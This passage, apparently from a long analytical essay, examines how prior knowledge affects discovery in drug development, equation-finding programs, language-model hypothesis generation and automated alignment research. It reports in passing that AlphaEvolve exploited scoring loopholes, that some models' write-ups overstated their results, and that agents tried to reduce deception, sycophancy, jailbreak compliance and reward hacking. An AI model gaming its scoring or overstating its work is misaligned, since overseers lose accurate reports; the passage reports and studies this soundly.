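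| | Swinney and Anthony, 2011 | Eder and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Target-based small molecules | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics | 25, counted separately | 33, counted as target-based |
| Found without a target | 28, counted as phenotypic | 33, of which 8 counted as phenotypic |

The rows leave out five drugs from the first count and two from the second.

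Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Developers usually design biologics, which are drugs such as antibodies, to act on a known target. Adding Swinney and Anthony's 25 biologics to their target-based total would give 42 drugs against 28, reversing their main result. Eder and colleagues reserved "phenotypic screening" for tests of large numbers of mostly random compounds. They put 25 of the 33 drugs found without a target in a separate "chemocentric" group, because the work had started from a compound whose effects were already known. These searches drew on plenty of prior knowledge even though they had no target hypothesis.

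The extra five years also mattered. Between the two counts, target-based small molecules rose by 28 and drugs found without a target by only five, though reclassification of older drugs may explain part of this. Eder and colleagues found that target-based drugs took a median of 20 years from first idea to approval, compared with 25 for other drugs. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985, about when the technology for target-based work arrived. Swinney and Anthony had therefore compared an established method with one that had barely had time to produce approved drugs.

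Both teams counted successes but not the number of programmes or their cost, so neither count measures yield. If companies had run 900 target-based programmes to get 45 drugs and 100 phenotypic ones to get eight, the phenotypic programmes would have succeeded more often (8% against 5%). If they had run 500 of each to get the same drugs, the target-based programmes would have succeeded more often (9% against 1.6%).

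### Genetic support for drug targets

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, did count failures. They collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. Of these pairs, 7.3% had genetic support, meaning that studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. They compared how often supported and unsupported pairs went from the first human trials to an approved drug.

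Pairs with genetic support succeeded 2.6 times as often as pairs without it. If about 10% of all programmes succeed and 7% have support, the success rate is roughly 23% with support and 9% without. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which result from faults in a single gene. The ratio depended on how confidently geneticists could identify the responsible gene, but hardly on the size of the variant's effect. A variant with little effect on disease risk can still identify a protein that a drug can alter much more strongly.

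A higher success rate for programmes does not mean that most disease genes make good targets. Minikel and colleagues counted the genes linked to type 2 diabetes and the approved drugs that act on them.

| Source of evidence | Genes | Targets of approved drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelian disease | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Scans before 2020 | 217 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Scans since 2020 | 645 | 2 | 0.3% |

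A company that picked genes at random from the scans would rarely find the target of an approved drug. The scans are more useful for choosing among targets that already look suitable for other reasons.

Companies also chose targets better than chance by their own judgement. Genetic evidence supports 0.69% of all possible gene-disease pairs, but 6.9% of the pairs that have reached human trials. Researchers discovered most of this evidence after the programmes had begun, so much of the tenfold enrichment probably reflects what companies already knew about biology. Some of it must come from Mendelian diseases whose genes were already known.

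### From unguided scan to prior knowledge

The genetic scans that now help companies choose drug targets used almost no theory of disease. Geneticists tested everything, used very large samples to meet the strict threshold, and produced a list of genes. A drug company can use that list as prior knowledge when it starts its own search. Chemists used Meta-DENDRAL's learned rules in the same way.

The quality of the list depends on matching each variant to the right gene, which takes some biological knowledge. Many variants lie outside genes, and it can be unclear which gene they affect. In *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies*, targets supported by variants that probably damage the protein were 2.84 times as likely to lead to approval. The ratio was 1.57 for indirect evidence that the disease variant also affects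 a molecular measurement, such as the gene's activity.

The benefit arrives slowly. In programmes that started from genetic evidence, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the genetic discovery, and approval came an average of 21 years after it. Companies have so far tested only 1.1% of the genetically supported pairs in human trials.

### Why the records do not settle the question

Genome-wide scans dropped the theory that guided candidate-gene studies, but they also used huge samples, a strict significance threshold and routine replication. These practices probably explain most of the scans' reliability, and candidate-gene researchers could have adopted all of them, as the osteoporosis project did. Replication rates still vary by trait. In *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, 99% of variants for resting pulse replicated but only 53% of those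 for eczema.

The drug records have a different weakness, because nobody assigned the methods at random. Companies may turn to phenotypic screening when a disease is too poorly understood to offer a target, which would give that method the harder problems. Genetic support may be more common for diseases that are easier to treat. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support helped most in fields with many known associations, and less where drugs mainly relieve symptoms.

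One of their comparisons removes part of this confounding. Companies often try the same drug against several diseases. Among drugs whose targets had genetic support for at least one disease, the odds of advancing to a later stage were 82% higher for the supported diseases than for the others. Differences between drugs cannot easily explain that gap, but differences between diseases could.

The retrospective studies also leave it unclear how well genetic evidence works when companies choose targets because of it, an objection raised in *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly answer it in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved*. They tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that Mendelian evidence did. A randomised trial would assign diseases to target-based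 and phenotypic teams with equal budgets and count the approved drugs. At the usual pace of drug development, a trial started now would produce results around 2050.

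## Giving or withholding knowledge: equation finders and language models

A researcher can run a computer program twice and withhold some knowledge the second time, whereas nobody can rerun thirty years of drug development without its theories. Programs that search for equations suit such experiments well because the researcher generates the data from a known law and can easily check whether the program has found it.

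### Units, symmetry and separability

Like BACON, later equation finders look for a formula that fits a table of numbers, but trying every formula soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Newton's law of gravitation, written with the coordinates of both masses, takes about 29 symbols. Nine variables and four arithmetic operations can form about 10³² strings of that length.

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, describe a program that shrinks the search by looking for properties that laws of physics often have. It solves the gravitation problem in four steps:

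1. Both sides of an equation must have the same units. The program uses this to replace the nine variables with six ratios, such as one mass divided by the other.
2. A neural network learns to predict the force from these ratios, so that the program can ask about cases missing from the table.
3. The program adds the same amount to two variables and checks whether the prediction changes. For two pairs of coordinates it does not, so only the difference within each pair matters, and four variables remain.
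4. The program tests whether the function is a product of parts that share no variables. With two variables, it compares f(x, y) with f(x, b) × f(a, y) / f(a, b) for fixed a and b, and the two always agree only if f is such a product. Here the masses separate from the coordinates, and polynomial fitting solves both parts.

Many other equations still need a brute-force search at the end, but on a much smaller problem. The program penalises formulas that come late in its list, because a longer list is more likely to contain one that fits by chance.

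AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while Eureqa, the best earlier program, found 71. Of 20 harder equations, AI Feynman found 18 and Eureqa found 3. Eureqa had no knowledge of physics, but its search used learned guidance. It made random changes to formulas and kept those that fitted best.

The two programs differ in too many ways for the gap between their results to show how much knowledge of physics helps. Running AI Feynman without the units is a cleaner comparison, and it solved only seven fewer of the 100 equations that way. Symmetry and separability probably matter more than units for the hardest problems. They are also fairly safe to use, because the program checks for them in the data before relying on them. But the check needs a lot of data. The gravitation problem took a million rows, while ten rows were enough for many equations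 that needed only units and a short brute-force search.

Udrescu and Tegmark also gave the program only the variables that appear in each law. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that such programs still depend on experts to prepare real data, especially to choose the coordinates.

### Trading axioms for data

The prior knowledge used in AI Feynman applies to most of physics. Another program, AI-Hilbert, takes a theory of the particular problem, written as polynomial equations called axioms. A law that follows from the axioms equals a sum of them, each multiplied by some polynomial. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) uses this to define the distance between a candidate law and a theory. The program looks for a law that is close to the theory and fits the data.

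One of its test cases is Einstein's law of time dilation, with a wrong axiom included among the correct ones. The clock is a pulse of light bouncing between two mirrors a distance d apart. At rest, a round trip takes t₀ = 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. If the clock moves sideways at speed v, a round trip takes time t, and the light follows a longer diagonal path of length L each way, where L² = d² + (vt/2)². Under the correct axiom, the light still travels at c, so t = 2L/c. Under the wrong one, light behaves like a ball thrown from a moving train and travels at √(c² + v²).

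The correct axiom leads to t² = t₀²/(1 − v²/c²), so a moving clock runs slow. With the wrong axiom, v cancels out and t = t₀ at every speed. Contradictory axioms together imply every equation, so the program limits how many axioms a derivation may use. Measurements of real moving clocks, which run slow, then favour the derivation with the correct axiom.

Good axioms reduce the amount of data needed. A general polynomial of degree four in the two clocks' frequencies and the speed has 35 coefficients, and determining them from data alone would take 34 exact and varied measurements. AI-Hilbert needs no data if its theory is complete and correct, but if the theory is faulty, it needs data that can reveal the error. Data from slow-moving clocks would not have helped here, because the two axioms lead to almost the same predictions at low speeds.

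### Equations a language model may already know

People have to write AI-Hilbert's axioms, whereas a language model learns its physics in training. It may also learn the answers, because the equations in the *Feynman Lectures* appear all over the web. This problem is called leakage, which means that the answer to a test, or something close to it, was in the training text. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) reports a sign of leakage on the Feynman problems, where a small language model's error dropped sharply instead of gradually.

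One remedy is to rewrite the laws. LLM-SRBench includes 111 problems made by solving a known equation for a different variable. Another 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones, and *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how these were checked to make sure each is solvable, new and plausible.

Experimenters can also hide what the variables mean. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that a language model exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations. It takes this as a sign of recall and recommends replacing the variables' names with labels such as x₀ and x₁. But the names also carry legitimate knowledge. A physicist who knows that x₀ is the length of a spring can rule out many formulas. If hiding the names lowers the score, the model may have lost access to a memorised answer or to useful theoretical knowledge.

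A third option is to change a physical law but keep its setting. In one world of the benchmark NewtonBench, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. General knowledge of physics still helps there, but the memorised equation is wrong.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using knowledge on NewtonBench and a set of simulated enzyme reactions. The table gives the share of problems where each method found the right form of the equation.

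| Method | Source of candidate equations | NewtonBench | Enzymes, easy | Enzymes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | Random changes, selected by fit | 24% | 33% | 0% |
| Language model alone | Training | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian experimental design | A fixed set of mechanisms | 11% | 78% | 0% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | Language models, then PySR | 68% | 56% | 43% |

The language model alone did worse than a program with no built-in physics, often because it defaulted to a textbook formula. In LLM-AutoSciLab, the same model only suggests competing mechanisms. The system runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most, and PySR helps fit the equations. Removing this way of choosing experiments lowered the scores considerably on every benchmark.

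Experiments chosen by disagreement mostly did worse than random ones in the simulations, where the scientists' theories contained no mechanisms. Experiments chosen this way succeeded here, which supports the objection that the simulations left out much of what a theory contributes to an experiment.

The enzyme results also show the risk of a narrow prior. The fixed set of mechanisms scored best on the easy problems, which follow textbook mechanisms, but failed on all the hard ones, which go beyond them. However, all these experiments were simulated, and the main model, GPT-4o-mini, was already old.

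### Recall and reasoning in newer models

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 models, including GPT-6, on 118 problems from current research. They first measured recall by giving each model only a description of the variables and asking for the published formula five times. A formula counted as recalled if the model got it right at least three times. Eleven formulas were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 were recalled by none.

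Each problem came in two versions. In one, the models looked for a formula that fitted real data better than the published one. In the other, they ran experiments in a simulator whose hidden law was the published formula with added or altered terms.

| Average across models | Formulas all models knew | Formulas no model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Found the published part of the altered law | 92% | 61% |
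| Found the whole altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Beat the published formula on real data | 12% | 36% |

Knowing the published formula helped the models find that part of the law but not the new terms. On a version of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the familiar part and none found the rest. The best model, GPT-6, found the whole law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model knew, so recalling the formula contributed little to its success.

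The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Familiar formulas may have led models to search less, or these formulas may be famous because they are hard to improve.

Huang and colleagues found that models often proposed better laws than they submitted. They had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, choose among its own answers to the real-data problems. When the number of answers rose from five to 20, the best score among them rose by about five points, on both fit to new data and scientific validity, but the score of the chosen answer rose by less than two. Giving the generator more knowledge would not fix this, because the model had already generated better answers than the ones it chose.

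Fit was also a poor guide to scientific validity. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting formula was more valid only about 54% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

### Theories from papers or from memory

Most scientific hypotheses are stated in sentences, which are harder to check than equations. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) compared theories that a language model wrote after reading papers with theories it wrote from memory. Their system, Theorizer, takes a question about AI research, finds up to 100 relevant papers, extracts the relevant results and prompts the model for theories that explain them. Using 13,744 papers and 100 questions, they generated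 2,856 theories in all, with an average of one or two laws each. Some prompts asked for accurate theories and others for novel ones.

Jansen and colleagues then looked for evidence in 4,554 papers published after the knowledge cutoffs of both the model and Theorizer. A language model derived about five predictions from each law and judged whether each paper supported or contradicted them.

| | Accurate, from memory | Accurate, from papers | Novel, from memory | Novel, from papers |
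|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws generated | 1,187 | 927 | 799 | 790 |
| Laws with evidence in later papers | 515 | 467 | 34 | 121 |
| Average support for tested predictions | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |

Reading papers made little difference to accurate theories, presumably because the model already knew the safe generalisations. It helped much more with novel theories. Their support rose from 34% to 61%, and more of the laws had evidence.

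Generating theories from papers also cost nearly seven times as much as generating them from memory. Multiplying the number of tested laws by their average support gives a rough measure of yield. For novel theories, the yield was about 74 from papers and 12 from memory, a ratio of about six, so the yield per dollar was roughly equal. For accurate theories, generating from memory yielded about seven times as much per dollar. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which would favour the method with the higher hit rate if each test were expensive.

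When Jansen and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, the model working from memory soon produced almost only duplicates, while theories based on papers stayed more varied. Spending seven times as much on the cheap method, working from memory, would therefore not produce seven times as many findings.

Theorizer's advantage may also come partly from having newer information. The model's training ended in June 2024, but Theorizer could read papers up to June 2025, and the test papers came from the six months after that.

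### Literature, data and tests

*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared hypotheses generated from published papers, from examples in a dataset and from both. The tasks included detecting deceptive reviews and AI-written text, and hypotheses were scored by how well they helped a language model classify new examples. Classification with hypotheses from both sources was about 16% more accurate than with those from papers alone, but only about 3% more accurate than with those from data alone. Data therefore contributed more than papers, although the model generating hypotheses from data could still use what it had learned in training.

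Better testing can matter as much as better proposals. Sengupta and colleagues report a false discovery rate below 5% for ExperiGen, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. The rate is the share of accepted hypotheses that data scientists rejected when they reviewed them by hand, so it could miss false hypotheses that look plausible.

The earlier methods also used language models to propose hypotheses, so much of the improvement probably came from ExperiGen's tests, which control for other explanations. ExperiGen applies the Bonferroni correction within each cycle of revisions to a hypothesis, but about five false ideas could still pass in a run of 100 cycles on false ideas.

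Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, tested what happens when a model's prior knowledge is wrong. They reversed five well-known patterns in 800 wildlife observations, for example by moving most of the autumn fungi to spring. Their system, DiscoPER, kept proposing hypotheses from memory but accepted only those that passed the same test on two separate parts of the data. Most proposals failed, and the accepted ones followed the altered patterns. With a dependable test, wrong prior knowledge led to wasted effort but not to false findings.

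On the unaltered data, DiscoPER found eight of nine patterns known from the ecological literature, without any description of what to look for. Two rival systems that received some guidance found three each. This is weak evidence that guidance narrows a search too much. The systems differed in other ways, and DiscoPER's model may have already learned the patterns.

### Searching for surprise

A system can also use a model's beliefs to steer its search away from expected results. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) favours results with high Bayesian surprise, a measure of how far the data shift the model's belief. The system asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, tests the hypothesis on a dataset, shows the model the result and asks again.

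Suppose the model answers "true" twice in ten attempts before the test. The method starts with one imaginary answer of each kind, so the belief is 3/12, or 25%. If all ten answers after the test are "true", the combined belief rises to 13/22, or 59%, and the result counts as surprising because the belief has crossed 50%. If only seven are "true", the belief rises to 10/22, or 45%, and the result does not count. The search spends more of its budget on lines of enquiry that have produced surprises, but still tries others.

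Testing 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more results that were surprising by the model's measure than other search methods using the same model. Experts also found 67% of these results surprising, so the model's surprise is a reasonable proxy for human surprise. But a result can be surprising because it is false. With the power and false-positive rate used earlier to illustrate Ioannidis's formula, a hypothesis that passes its test is 94% likely to be true if its prior probability was 50%, but 64% likely if it was 10%.

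*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested such systems on 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted causal mechanisms and checked each proposed hypothesis by intervening in the simulation.

| Method | Proposals that were correct | Planted mechanisms found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that could not analyse the data with code | 18% | 33% |
| AutoDiscovery | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Code, a general programming agent | 31% | 39% |
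| HypAgent, the paper's own system | 47% | 51% |

AutoDiscovery did only slightly better than a model that could not run tests. The paper suggests that searching for surprising results may favour odd correlations over real but unsurprising causes. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AutoDiscovery is designed to find surprising results, not to list every cause.

HypAgent removes from the data the effects it has already explained, so that strong effects do not hide weak ones, and then refines each promising idea. Without the refinement, its share of correct proposals fell from 47% to 16%. Knowing which variables are likely to matter is only part of identifying a mechanism. In 69% of the cases where HypAgent missed a mechanism, it had found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong.

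### Expert hints and exact checks

In mathematics, a program can often check a proposal exactly, so a bad hint wastes time but cannot make a false answer pass. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, many of which involved finding a mathematical object that was as large, small or dense as possible. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs that construct such objects, scores the results and builds on the best.

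Georgiev and colleagues found that insightful expert advice in the prompt almost always improved results significantly. This is a judgement from their experience with many problems, and it does not count the expert's time. They chose the advice themselves, so it was probably better than the average theory. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring, for example where a program checked a condition only approximately. An exact check has to cover everything the mathematician cares about.

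### When the prior contains the answer

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Of the two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

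Knowledge may not explain the whole improvement, because the newer models may also have been more capable. Even if it does, the models were partly reproducing a method rather than discovering one. A prior that already contains the answer raises the score without raising the yield. Sengupta and colleagues' literature search illustrates the difference, since about 60% of ExperiGen's statistically significant hypotheses were already in published work.

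Testing a model on papers that appeared after its training reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, because researchers discuss ideas and post early results long before the final paper, and the model may have read them.

Artificial worlds can also favor a language model's guesses when another language model helped design them. In *Searching for What Matters*, one Claude model proposed the mechanisms to plant and another searched for them. Two models with similar training may tend to propose the same mechanisms, which could help explain how a model that could not run tests found a third of those planted. Huang and colleagues also used AI agents to write their altered laws. Language models do not choose the mechanisms found in nature, so these benchmarks may overstate the value of a model's prior knowledge.

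### When a language model keeps the score

Language models also judge most of these experiments, since no person could read thousands of hypotheses. They do well when the question is narrow. In LLM-SRBench, a model's verdicts on whether two equations were equivalent matched people's in 94.6% of 130 cases. In Huang and colleagues' study, each model judge agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

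Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether a new hypothesis is true. In Jansen and colleagues' study, the model that wrote the novel theories from memory estimated that 67% of the theories' predictions would hold, but later papers supported 34%. A judge with similar training could share this overconfidence and give high scores to whatever sounds plausible to language models.

Training on such scores makes the problem worse. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models compare hypotheses and trained another model on the steps that led to the preferred ones. After two rounds, the trained model's average quality score from automated judges rose from 4.86 to 5.39. Some of that gain may come from learning what automated judges score highly. Human raters also scored successive versions of its hypotheses higher, but by only 0.07 points per revision.

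Zhong and colleagues also checked for links to research published later and found them for 6.3% of DiscoveryRSI's hypotheses and 2.5% of GPT-6's. A later paper counted as a link if it supplied something useful for investigating the hypothesis, such as a measurement or a comparison, even if it didn't confirm the hypothesis.

Even a test against later papers depends on the judge's accuracy when relevant papers are rare. For the novel theories written from memory, Jansen and colleagues' judge found relevant experiments in only 47 of 3,199 comparisons between laws and papers. If it wrongly identified evidence in just 1% of the irrelevant papers, about 32 of those 47 would be mistakes. At the same error rate, about 29 of the 221 cases found for the novel theories based on papers would be mistakes. The judge's errors could therefore partly explain the gap between 34% and 61% support, and experts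 could check this by reading all 268 cases.

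## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

When researchers can measure what a hypothesis achieves, they do not have to judge it by how plausible it sounds. Two alignment studies from 2026, both run mainly at the AI company Anthropic, used problems with a numerical score. They gave these problems to teams of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human guidance. Both studies also varied the guidance the agents received, and the results seem to conflict. Distinct starting directions helped a great deal in the first study, but experienced researchers' ideas brought no measurable benefit in the second.

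### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Wen and colleagues chose the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels. It stands in for people supervising future AI systems more capable than themselves. The task was to tell which of two chat replies is better. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion.

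They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75. The research group EleutherAI points out that a strong model that imitated the weak model perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. A good method therefore has to keep the strong model from learning the weak model's mistakes.

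Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The comparison between human and machine ideas was unequal. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with working code for the researchers' versions. The agents also worked far longer than the 112 hours that two people would work in a week at eight hours a day. One of the four published methods trains the strong model only on labels that the weak model is confident about. An agent's method that scored 0.68 begins in much the same way, then continues on all the labels with a lower learning rate. Part of the agents' advantage may therefore come from trying many variations on known ideas.

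Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that agents that run many cheap experiments might "brute force" findings that would otherwise take good research judgement. One method that scored 0.93 used a known technique to look inside the strong model for a pattern that separates true from false, then gave more weight to the weak model's labels where they agreed with that pattern. A program making random changes to training code would be very unlikely to arrive at this method, so the agents were not generating hypotheses by brute force in the strict sense.

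### Entropy collapse

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team received its own deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. The second team received no direction. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score, although the undirected team still reached almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

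The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Assigned directions prevented this narrowing, which is called entropy collapse. To measure it, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each point. The entropy is 3.2 bits when nine agents work on nine different families, 0.9 bits when six work on one family and three on another, and zero when all nine work on the same family.

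Copies of one model start with the same prior, so they tend to think of the same ideas. Sharing results can then make their ideas even more similar. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,000 machine-learning experiments run by AI agents. Entropy fell from 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents converged on one model, then rose to 3.8 when the system reserved part of the budget for diversity. The paper suggests that a shared leaderboard caused the convergence, although 78% of the experiments have no reliable record of which agent ran them. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar narrowing among agents that edit code. Edits survive if they reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved.

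The evidence that directions help comes from one team with directions and one without. Agents in a team read one another's findings, so nine agents count as a single observation. The directions gave agents prior knowledge about promising areas, but they may have helped only by leading the agents to try different approaches. A third team whose agents were told only to avoid one another's approaches could have separated the effect of that knowledge from the effect of variety.

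### Ideas and workflows fixed in advance

More detailed guidance seemed to do harm. Wen and colleagues noticed this while developing the system and did not confirm it at full scale, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the main comparison.

In some development runs, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the search began. The agents then made much less progress than they did with vague directions. The pool leaned heavily toward a few approaches, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and agents that were committed to them wasted computing time they could have redirected after the first poor results. These runs suggest that Claude's guesses were much better once it had some results to learn from. They do not test expert theory, because a language model wrote the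 ideas.

Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. The workflow required them to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, test it, train the model and analyse the result, in that order. Agents without a fixed workflow often ran a small experiment to check an idea's premise before starting a full training run.

Wen and colleagues also argue against evolutionary search, which selects and mutates ideas by their scores alone. If a promising method fails because its learning rate is too high, the low score counts against the whole idea. An agent that reads the training log can correct the learning rate and try again. Prior knowledge can thus raise the yield by helping an agent retest a good hypothesis that was badly tested, even if that knowledge played no part in choosing it.

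### From chat replies to code and production

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 comes from a test that had guided their search. To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to checking mathematical answers and computer code. They adjusted the settings for each task but not the methods.

Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still doubled the human baseline. Luck on the chat test therefore cannot explain most of this method's gain. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code, so a method's success can depend on unstated conditions.

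A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, improved the score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* follows Anthropic's summary in saying that this trial tested the agents' best method. Wen and colleagues say it tested a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. They suspect that forcing the production model to answer A or B in a single token was a poor way to extract its preferences, but they tried no alternative. One failure with one method is weak evidence that the agents' discoveries do not transfer, but the study has no successful production trial.

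### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten well-known alignment failures. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A monitoring model checked the code before each training run, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard.

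The scoring program measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%. A method that made no improvement on one benchmark would score zero overall. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

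The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for its goal.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, narrowly for deception (82% against 68%) and widely for jailbreaks (67% against 10%). Anthropic highlights a contrast of 85% with 20% for deception, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents also had two days to revise their ideas in response to results, while the researchers could not revise theirs. Chen and colleagues do not treat the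 experiment as a direct comparison between humans and agents.

### Starting from a researcher's idea

A better test of the human ideas is whether they help the agents. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs on the same failures in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets performed about equally well.

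The human ideas may have contained little that the agents lacked. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. Language models rated the novelty of the best human ideas for sycophancy and power seeking at 36 and 41 out of 100, and the novelty of the agents' best methods at 39 and 42. The experiment therefore measured what one human idea adds to a literature survey, a model's training and two days of feedback, which is much less than the full value of prior knowledge.

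Paying a researcher for an idea could more than double the cost of a run without measurably improving the result. Running five agents for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost about $960, excluding the graphics processors. A researcher's idea cost up to $1,200, based on eight hours of work at $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas, to see whether a more varied start would help. On the jailbreak problem, they ran seven teams of this kind, seven whose agents shared one idea, and seven with no human ideas. Entropy started at 1.9 bits with five ideas and 1.5 with one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though by less than the margin of error.

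### What the literature added and what it narrowed

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Literature survey | Internet access | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Removing the survey from a team without internet access cut the result from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is the closest either study comes to withholding theoretical knowledge, but each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps in the table. Removing internet access appeared to raise the result by six points, which is probably noise. The agents without a survey still had whatever the model had learned about the literature in training.

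The literature seems to have narrowed the search as well. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods relied on the same published approach, in which the model learns from its own answers that do not give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. On two other failures, however, the agents switched to preference optimisation when it began to do better.

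To push the agents away from familiar ideas, Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which a language model rejected any proposal it judged too predictable. The best methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the benchmark, these methods scored higher than the ordinary run's for sycophancy and matched them for power seeking.

The results were different under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses. The novel power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one. The novel sycophancy method had done better on the benchmarks, but under Petri it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. There was only one search for each failure, so these results show only that forcing novelty can help or hurt.

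Restricting the kinds of method allowed had a much larger effect. When the agents working on sycophancy could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one more technique, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. The unrestricted run reached 26.4%. The most restricted run proposed more methods than either of the others, so proposing more methods did not make up for excluding the useful ones. Lagramge's grammar for equations imposed the same kind of limit. These are single runs too, but a difference of 22 points is harder to attribute to noise than one of six or nine.

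### Why directions helped in only one study

The two studies gave agents different kinds of guidance and compared it with different alternatives.

| Study | Guidance | Compared with | Teams of each kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
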